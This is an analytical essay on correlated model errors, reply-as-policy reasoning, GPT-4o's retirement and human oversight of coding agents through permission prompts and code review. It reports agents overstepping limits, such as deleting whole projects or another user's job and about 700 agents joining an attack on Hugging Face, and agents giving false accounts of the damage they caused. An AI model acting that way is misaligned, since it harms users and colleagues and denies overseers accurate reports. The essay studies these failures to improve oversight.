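Copies of a model can still disagree, because each reply involves random draws. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a question 30% of the time. If a user asks five times and takes the majority answer, her chance of being wrong falls to about 16%. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the same procedure raises it to about 84%. Taking the majority answer makes her more likely to end up with the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

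In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much of the error in models' answers is random. They asked 15 models 529 questions that people can only answer by estimating, and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. They then divided the error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part that varied between those answers.

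The error shared by all copies accounted for about 91% of the variation in errors for the typical model. Averaging 30 copies' answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. It would have fallen by 74–79% if the copies had been as likely to overestimate as to underestimate on each question. The copies answered separately and their remaining errors were unrelated, so they were drawing independently from a distribution centred on the wrong number rather than influencing one another.

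When copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of the answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared stayed the same. A user who watched the copies converge might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that they had worked out the answer.

Raising the temperature changed the group's error by about 1% at most. Giving the copies different prompts seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant once Fortuna and Bertalanič allowed for the number of comparisons. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) also reports that assigning copies different strategies in competition mathematics, such as working backwards, did not fix their shared mistakes.

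These results come from small models with their reasoning modes switched off, and from questions where every copy had the same information. A difference in information is likely to matter more than a difference in wording. If the user gives another copy the accounting standard and the delivery records, that copy could correct a rule the first one got wrong. Even a copy with the same context can catch an occasional slip, and it is a weak second opinion mainly when the error comes from the weights.

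### Asking a different model

A model from another company has different weights but often makes the same mistakes. Companies train on much of the same public text, and some questions have wrong answers that look right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

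Developers often use panels of models to grade other models' work, and two papers estimate how many independent judges such a panel is equivalent to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten judges choosing the better of two replies. The table compares both panels with the estimation experiment.

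| Advisers | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one small model, estimating quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 answers from different small models, estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 9 different models, judging | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 different models, judging | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The correlations depend on the task as well as on the models, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also compares two judges whose training differed only in its random seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Using a different model therefore lowers the correlation more than repeating the training with a new seed, but the errors are still far from independent.

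Suppose the user's assistant is wrong on 10% of accounting questions, another model is wrong equally often, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. When the first is wrong, the second will also be wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. The second model is still worth asking, because if the two disagree she knows at least one is wrong, though she learns much less when they agree.

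A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model was right.

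Some of this agreement is inevitable, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in tests of 38 models on ten benchmarks. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Both averages are low, but the researchers estimated chance agreement partly from how often the other models chose each wrong answer. Agreement on a misconception common to nearly all models therefore counts mostly as chance, though users are least likely to discover this kind of error by asking other models.

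Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. They make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

### Why a reply becomes a policy

An accountant who gets an odd question can look at the client's face, recall their past dealings or call the client's office, but a model has only its context. If 1,000 people send the same message in the same context, the model gives all of them the same probabilities over possible replies, whatever their reasons for asking.

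*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Because so many people send Claude similar messages, it describes Claude's decisions as "more like *policies* than individual choices". Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the question "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic thinks Claude should explain which chemicals not to mix. It wants Claude to be more hesitant when asked for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

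Suppose an answer gives each honest user one unit of benefit and lets each malicious user cause H units of harm. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, answering everyone does more good than harm as long as H is below 999. That might justify an answer about cleaning products but not one about biological weapons, where H could be in the billions. Anthropic therefore says that some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one user in a million would misuse them, while others are fine even if most users have bad intentions, because the possible harm is so small.

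Random variation between replies doesn't avoid this. If a model refused a dangerous request nine times out of ten, a determined user could keep asking and would succeed after ten attempts on average, while many honest users would give up after one. But refusing everyone denies the answer to the 999 honest users. People who complain that an assistant treats them like criminals may have good intentions, but the model can't distinguish them from someone who sends the same words with worse ones.

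Anthropic applies similar reasoning to opinions. A columnist who nudges readers towards her politics is one voice among many, but a model that nudges everyone in the same direction could make a society's views more uniform. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views.

Anthropic's constitution considers an AI agent that finds evidence of a massive fraud by the business it works for. A human employee might go to the police, but Anthropic wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue, partly because Claude often has limited context and may not know of an innocent explanation or an investigation already under way. It can't always verify claims or consult a colleague, and somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke a harmful intervention. Claude also operates at scale, so its errors can "compound or be duplicated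 across conversations" and may be harder to correct.

Scale multiplies the benefits of reporting as well as the harms, so scale alone doesn't make reporting a worse choice. Suppose the evidence is misleading in 5% of cases. Reporting all of 1,000 cases would mean accusing about 50 innocent businesses and exposing about 950 guilty ones. The ratio is the same as for a single employee with equally good evidence.

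Scale is a reason for caution when errors are related. Limited context and claims the model can't verify make individual mistakes more likely, and because the same model runs in many conversations, those mistakes are more likely to happen together. If the model mistakes a common bookkeeping practice for fraud, it could report every business that follows the practice, possibly before anyone noticed the mistake. Someone who finds a forged email that provokes a report can also reuse it against other targets.

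Duplication also complicates a safeguard that Anthropic hopes to preserve. People who seize power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help. But while 1,000 soldiers have different consciences, 1,000 copies of a model will tend to refuse or comply together, and an argument that persuades one copy may well persuade the rest.

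### The comparison with a professional

Anthropic gives Claude considerable room for judgment and compares this with the trust people place in experienced senior professionals, who don't have to follow rigid checklists. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object to the comparison in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, written for the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on online safety. They argue that professionals earn discretion by being accountable as well as skilled. A professional who makes a bad decision can lose her licence or her job, and clients can sue her, but Claude faces no such consequences. In their view, Anthropic therefore claims the professional's credibility for Claude without the accountability that justifies it.

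Wimmer and colleagues are right that skill alone doesn't explain why people trust professionals. An independent board can stop a careless accountant from practising, but no such board decides whether Claude may keep advising people. They also worry that describing a harmful outcome as something Claude "decided" draws attention away from the company that built and deployed the model.

But they go too far in saying that there is "no liability to attach". Customers can leave, and a court can order the company to pay damages, though how often a court would do so is a separate legal question. Anthropic also gives Claude less freedom than the comparison suggests. It prohibits some actions absolutely and wants Claude to strongly prefer conventional behaviour when it suspects wrongdoing. An accountant who found a fraud would generally have more freedom to act on her own judgment.

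We can learn something about millions of conversations by testing one model, whereas an accountancy exam assesses only one accountant. A company can also withdraw a bad model everywhere at once, which no licensing board can do to a profession. However, the company usually decides for itself whether to withdraw it, and the decision also affects people the model worked well for.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

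OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, while other accounts say only that it did so within days.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and more options for adjusting their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

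Even 0.1% would be 800,000 people if OpenAI based the figure on 800 million users, though daily users are fewer than weekly ones and the company gave no total. The figure also counts only people who selected an older model, so it doesn't measure how many would have preferred it as the default.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (27.7% versus 14.9%).

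*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts. About 23,000 gave a reason for keeping the model. The most common reasons were trust and a continuing relationship (37% of these posts), the style and quality of its replies (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent alternative (28%). Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a history of working together.

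Neither study shows what most users thought. People who post under a protest hashtag have already taken a side, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the studies show that people who relied on GPT-4o for different things, from a business routine to a friendship, lost them on the same day because of one company's decision. When an accountant retires, by contrast, only her own clients have to adjust.

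Users' attachment to a model isn't always a reason to keep it. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance, so some of what users were defending was what the company wanted to reduce. That may be a good reason to make a change, but how much notice users should get is a separate question. They got about two weeks in 2026, and many got none in 2025.

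### Weights, conversation or character

One protester, whose companion Rui ran on the model 4o, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A user's relationship could be with the model's weights, the conversation, or the character that appears in it. These normally come together, but companies can change them separately.

| The user's partner is... | Same weights, memory erased | New weights, memory kept | Two chats at once |
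|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Same partner, who has forgotten her | A different partner | One partner in both |
| The conversation | A different partner | Same partner, if the conversation continues | Two partners |
| The character | Same partner, if the character returns | Same partner, if the new model reproduces the character | One character, appearing twice |

If the partner is the weights, erasing its memory is like a friend getting amnesia, and the protester lost Rui when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. But OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times under the same name, including in the flattering update of April 2025, so on this view its users had already lost a partner more than once. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o would remain available through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. But according to Wu, the latest fixed version there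 dates from November 2024, so it isn't the one people last used in ChatGPT.

Two simultaneous chats cause more trouble for the view that a user's conversation partner is the model's weights. Suppose she asks for advice about a supplier in two windows, and the model recommends keeping the supplier in one and dropping it in the other. On this view, her partner holds both opinions at once, and neither chat can access the other. Her partner is also talking to many strangers at the same time, in whatever manner each has asked for.

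The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the weights as the speaker for similar reasons. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he argues that a model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies too much between contexts to belong to one coherent speaker. He also rejects the hardware, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive messages in one conversation, and one chip may serve many people at once.

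That leaves the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines are used. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post about Chalmers's view, compares this to an online shopping cart. Many servers maintain the cart, but it is real enough that a customer can put things in it and find them later.

A virtual instance still depends on one model, and products can switch models partway through a conversation. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes this as a virtual entity bound to a memory thread based on a conversation.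 He says it has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which lets him discuss what we talk to without assuming that it has a genuine mind.

This view fits the two windows well, since they contain two partners who can disagree. It also implies that if GPT-5 continued an old conversation with Rui, the protester would be talking to the same partner as before. Product memory makes the boundaries less clear because notes from one conversation can enter another, so anyone who holds this view has to specify how much must carry over for the thread to continue.

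The protester would presumably deny that Rui survived, but that doesn't refute Chalmers, because Chalmers is asking what the user talks to and the protester is saying what mattered about it. A man whose personality changes after a brain injury is still the same man, yet his wife may feel that she has lost the person she married. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", which suggests a similar mixture of continuity and loss.

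The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is a lasting conversation partner. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and this is too little to sustain an individual over time. He calls the apparent partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward much internal information about earlier text. They count 64,000 connections from the previous 100 tokens to the next prediction in Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than current leading ones.

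Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights already determine all this information, since a server can delete it and recompute it from them. The dispute is then about whether continuity requires something those two don't determine, or whether an ongoing process that uses the information is enough. When a conversation switches from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the new model can read GPT-4o's words, but it can't use GPT-4o's internal numbers and has to compute its own. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the virtual instance over the thread, and on their view a switch of model brings in a new individual even if the conversation reads smoothly.

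They also take seriously the idea that the partner is a character. Post-training gives a model a default character, and researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to character traits. People who wanted to keep GPT-4o mentioned its style far more often than their shared history, which fits this idea. But Rui probably also depended on a name and whatever the user had told him. Erasing the memory could remove those, changing the weights could alter his manner, and either change might be enough to lose him. With two chats open, the same character could be in two conversations that soon differ.

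For someone who uses an assistant mainly for work, whether it is still the same assistant after its model is replaced can depend on the purpose. Suppose the company changes the model but keeps the user's stored notes. The notes still include her preference for short emails, and the assistant may greet her in the same friendly way. But when she checked its arithmetic, she was testing the old model, and nothing on the screen suggests that it has been replaced.

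## Supervising agents that produce more than people can check

Software carries out an agent's output directly, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has read it, whereas a chat assistant's mistake has no effect until someone acts on it. Suppose the user with the quarterly report gives the whole job to an agent on her computer. The agent opens the sales files, writes a program to total them, updates the spreadsheet and saves the finished report in a folder she shares with her colleagues. To supervise it, she has to notice a wrong step and stop the agent before the step does damage.

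A user may not have time to read everything an agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each message from a user led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic also had a model rate each user's expertise from the transcript. Experts, who are best able to check the work, had more of it to check, since a typical expert's message led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's.

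There can also be too many agents for people to follow. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that during a July 2026 evaluation involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents, about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

### Four conditions and one permission prompt

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a supervisor can do this only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She needs the self-control to decide on any available course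 of action and follow it through. She also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests.

Suppose the agent has finished the report and asks for permission to run this command:

`rsync -a --delete report/ shared/`

The command copies the contents of her report folder into the shared folder. It also deletes everything in the shared folder that isn't in hers, including her colleagues' files. She has never seen this command before, and the prompt offers two buttons, Allow and Deny.

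The Deny button gives her causal power if it works. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that has no effect. She loses this power once she clicks Allow, because the command will probably finish before she can change her mind.

She can find out much less. She can see the word "delete" but may assume that it refers to temporary files. To judge the command, she would need to know what it does and what her colleagues keep in the folder, and the prompt shows neither. She could ask the agent, but its explanation might omit a fact she needs, as reasoning traces often do.

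A supervisor's self-control depends on the work she has just been doing. If the first 39 permission prompts were harmless, she may click Allow on the fortieth before reading it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. They treat this as a failure of oversight even though the person means well, so the remedy may be to redesign the job rather than look for a better person to do it.

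She does not want to harm her colleagues, but she wants to send the report in ten minutes. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who has to both invite the best candidates to interview and check an AI hiring tool for unfairness. The user with the report is both the agent's customer and its supervisor, so choosing Deny delays her own work.

If she clicks Allow, the record will show that a person approved the deletion. But according to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make someone morally responsible, so a person who clicks without understanding is not fully responsible for the result. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that supervisors agree. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. The user still has some responsibility,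 since she could have denied the command or looked it up. She has less as the prompts multiply, because nobody can look up 40 commands in an afternoon and still get much help from the agent.

### Approving each action or watching and interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. She can instead let it run without asking, watch what it does and interrupt when something looks wrong. Approving each action lets her stop a harmful one before it happens, but it constantly interrupts her. Watching leaves her free to think about the work as a whole, but it protects her only against mistakes that unfold slowly or that she can undo.

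As people gain experience with agents, they move from approving each action to watching the agent work. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

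Anthropic thinks this probably reflects a change of strategy. New users rarely need to interrupt because they have already approved each step, while experienced users let the agent work until it needs redirecting. They may also have become better at judging when to step in. On this reading, experienced users shift their attention from routine steps to the ones that matter.

But the figures also fit growing complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. A typical session has four turns, so if turns are independent, about 69% of such sessions would have no interruption. Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing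 too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone.

The interruption rate can't settle the matter because it mixes three quantities. Let e be the share of turns in which the agent goes wrong, c the share of those that the user interrupts, and f the share of sound turns that she interrupts. The rate is then

e × c + (1 − e) × f.

Suppose for simplicity that a user interrupts an agent only when it makes a mistake. As a beginner, she gives it easy tasks. It makes mistakes in 6% of turns and she interrupts 5% of turns, so she catches 83% of its mistakes. Later she gives it harder tasks. It makes mistakes in 18% of turns and she interrupts 9%, so she catches only half of them, even though her interruption rate has nearly doubled. If the agent had made mistakes in only 10% of turns on the harder tasks, she would have caught 90% of them with the same interruption rate.

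Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. Selection may also contribute, since only people who found the agent useful will have reached 750 sessions, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Because the figures are averages, the users who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt.

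Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may therefore be a better sign than more interventions.

To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know how many harmful or unwanted actions occurred and how many the user stopped before they took effect. With users' consent, a company could insert harmless test actions that clearly exceed the task, such as a request to rename a folder the user never mentioned. Anthropic's reading would be supported if experienced users caught more of these than beginners on equally difficult tasks, and complacency would be supported if they caught fewer. Following the same people over time would show whether they had changed or the less trusting ones had left.

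Supervision also seems less common on complex tasks. In Anthropic's study of actions that agents took through its public API, some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are probably too high.

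### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

Programmers have long checked one another's work. Someone who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, asks for corrections or just leaves comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how people on the code-sharing site GitHub reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. It covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

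| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22%. Approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. This comparison may be more reliable, because the busiest reviewers could make up more of the last tenth than of the first. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

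Reviewers hadn't become more lenient toward human-written code. In January 2025, agents' pull requests had a lower approval rate than human-written ones in the same projects (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By June, the agents' rate had risen and the human rate had fallen, leaving the agents' rate about 10 points higher. These figures compare groups of reviews from an overlapping pool of people. Only 26 reviewers had enough data for Yu and colleagues to make the same comparison for individuals.

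Better agents could explain much of this. The four agents that supplied most of the data all received updates during 2025. If their code improved, reviewers should have approved more of it and commented on it less, even if reviews of human-written code showed no such trend. The comparison with human code is therefore good evidence against general leniency among reviewers, but it doesn't count against improvement in the agents' code.

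Yu and colleagues favour habituation, in which people inspect less closely after many good experiences. They point out that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. The two are hard to tell apart, which weakens this evidence. Each reviewer's count rises as the months pass, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so a statistical model has little data for separating the two effects. The pull requests also stayed about the same size, which shows that the agents weren't just submitting smaller changes but doesn't show whether their quality changed.

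Yu and colleagues base their main argument on the finding that the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. They reason that a reviewer who had sensibly raised her opinion of the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of how closely people read, because they usually point out problems. A reviewer who reads every line and finds fewer problems will also comment less and approve more. Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the reviewers' trust was rational.

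Researchers could test this by giving new reviewers a mix of early and late pull requests with the dates removed. If the new reviewers found equally serious flaws in both, but the original reviewers had missed more of the flaws in the late ones, habituation would be the better explanation. Until then, the study shows that reviewers treat agents' code differently as they gain experience, but not that they have become worse at judging it.

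The median time from a pull request's submission to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the requests were probably waiting in longer queues. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites other work consistent with this. Murphy-Hill and others linked adopting coding agents at Microsoft to a lasting rise in the number of pull requests developers completed. Gao and others found that pull requests co-written with AI went through faster than those written by humans alone and received fewer comments and reviews.

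Even a careful reviewer can run out of time when agents produce more work. Suppose she has two hours a day to review pull requests and needs ten minutes to review each one properly, so she can review 12. If agents double the number to 24, she has to halve the time she spends on each or leave half of them waiting. With less time for each, she will probably miss more mistakes, so the agents would have to make far fewer per pull request to keep the number in the finished program from rising.

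### Actions that the prompt permits and the user didn't want

Permission prompts have a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentage alone doesn't prove fatigue, because attentive users would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were sensible. The important question is whether users reject the requests that aren't sensible.

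*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Reviewing the code may not reveal these actions, because an agent can delete a file or read a password while writing a good program. Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than others did. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts, but it suggests that telling people about the dangers won't be enough to make them review actions closely.

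*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 a demonstrated way to cause it, and 83 a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. People are more likely to report damage than uneventful use, so the collection can't show how often agents damage files, but it is more useful for showing how the damage happens.

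Prompts often show a command but not its effects. Even an expert may be unable to predict these effects, which can depend on other files and programs on the computer. The agent often has no better information. In 68% of the cases where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, it continued as though nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of events. Most users noticed the damage at once, but among cases with known outcomes, 40% involved harm that nobody could fully reverse, while 31% were easy to repair.

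In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but did too much. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. In 38 reports the agent ignored an instruction that was still in its context, and in 28 the instruction had disappeared when the software compacted the conversation. In an example from Anthropic's own incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

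A permission system may allow an agent to do more than the user asked. For example, permission to delete files in a project covers every file, even if the user's request covered only a few. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They base this advice on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as file changes and logs, and were less sure how agents used data or made decisions. They looked more closely at actions that were risky or didn't fit the task, and their scrutiny also depended on how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had.

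Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may come from fatigue. Suppose the user with the report has allowed the agent to copy files 20 times, perhaps only because she was tired of answering. The software might offer to stop asking about copying and then, without asking, run the command that empties her colleagues' folder.

### Rules that mostly say "ask me"

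Users could avoid much of this by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second had a model review them. The third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

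The group with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the group that approved every action. But it blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than that group did, and 14.5 points less than automated review did. The rules didn't reliably save time either, once Yan included the time people spent setting them.

Most participants decided little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to decide when the action came up. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment.

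Choosing "ask" is understandable, because the user with the report can't say in March whether she will want an agent to delete something in May, and a "never" rule would stop it from clearing out its own temporary files. But "ask" protects her only if she answers well. The 35 people with four rules each faced 245 unwanted actions in total, and about 60% of those actions went ahead. The reported difference implies that roughly 40% went ahead when people approved every action individually.

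Yan's experiment doesn't show why people who received fewer prompts approved more of the unwanted actions, because the three designs differed in several ways and Yan compares them as wholes. One guess is that participants felt their rules had already dealt with the danger. They also had no real money or files at stake, and might have been more careful with their own. Still, the result counts against the idea that people judge each prompt better when there are fewer of them.

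### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that compiles a sales report would not normally count. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

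The Article lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate in the circumstances. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. They must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Article calls automation bias.

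Sterz and colleagues, who analysed a near-final text in 2024, match these items to their conditions. Understanding and interpretation provide epistemic access, while the powers to override and stop provide causal power and require self-control. Awareness of automation bias bears on both epistemic access and self-control. Article 26(2) also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Little in the Act directly addresses intentions, though its penalties give companies a reason to comply.

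They find it odd that the Article names automation bias but leaves out other psychological problems, such as exhaustion. Awareness of automation bias may also do little to prevent it. The bias is most likely when a system works well, because people can then reasonably turn their attention to something else. After a long period without trouble, people may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Even a supervisor who knows this will have trouble staying alert for an error that appears once a month.

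The Article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a company could comply by letting someone watch the system and interrupt it, if that is effective for that system. Anthropic argues against such a requirement, saying it would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions, but its conclusion fits the evidence on prompts reasonably well. Proving that any arrangement works is harder. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will eventually have to decide what "effective" means, because the Article is vague and technical standards can't settle the question.

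These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Matching remedies to the missing condition

A remedy works only if it supplies what the supervisor lacks. A larger stop button won't help the user with the report if she doesn't know anything is wrong, and a clear explanation won't help her if it comes after the command has run.

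Clearer prompts improve epistemic access. Instead of showing the `rsync` command, the prompt could read, "This will copy 3 files and delete 212 others, 190 of which belong to other people." She could judge that in seconds. Salerno and colleagues also want prompts to show whether an action is reversible, and to let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. The current Deny button doesn't let her specify whether she objects to the deletion or to sharing the report at all.

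Reducing the number of prompts is meant to protect self-control by saving attention for the important ones. Yan's results show that this can fail, so the timing and content of the remaining prompts matter. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than once at the end. That preference doesn't show that they caught more errors, but a checkpoint after the agent has totalled the sales columns would at least let the user correct the totals before the report depends on them.

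Making an agent's actions reversible lets the user change the outcome after the agent acts as well as before. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also records the state of the files along the way, so the agent can see what a command did and undo it. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them before they reached the real files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less input from the user.

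This would have saved her colleagues' files if she had looked at the list of changes before accepting it. But people might approve a long list at the end of the day as quickly as they approve a prompt, and some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a password, can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions through its API appeared irreversible, but at ten actions per message, that would still be about one for every 12 or 13 messages. Software could let reversible actions through and ask for approval only before irreversible ones.

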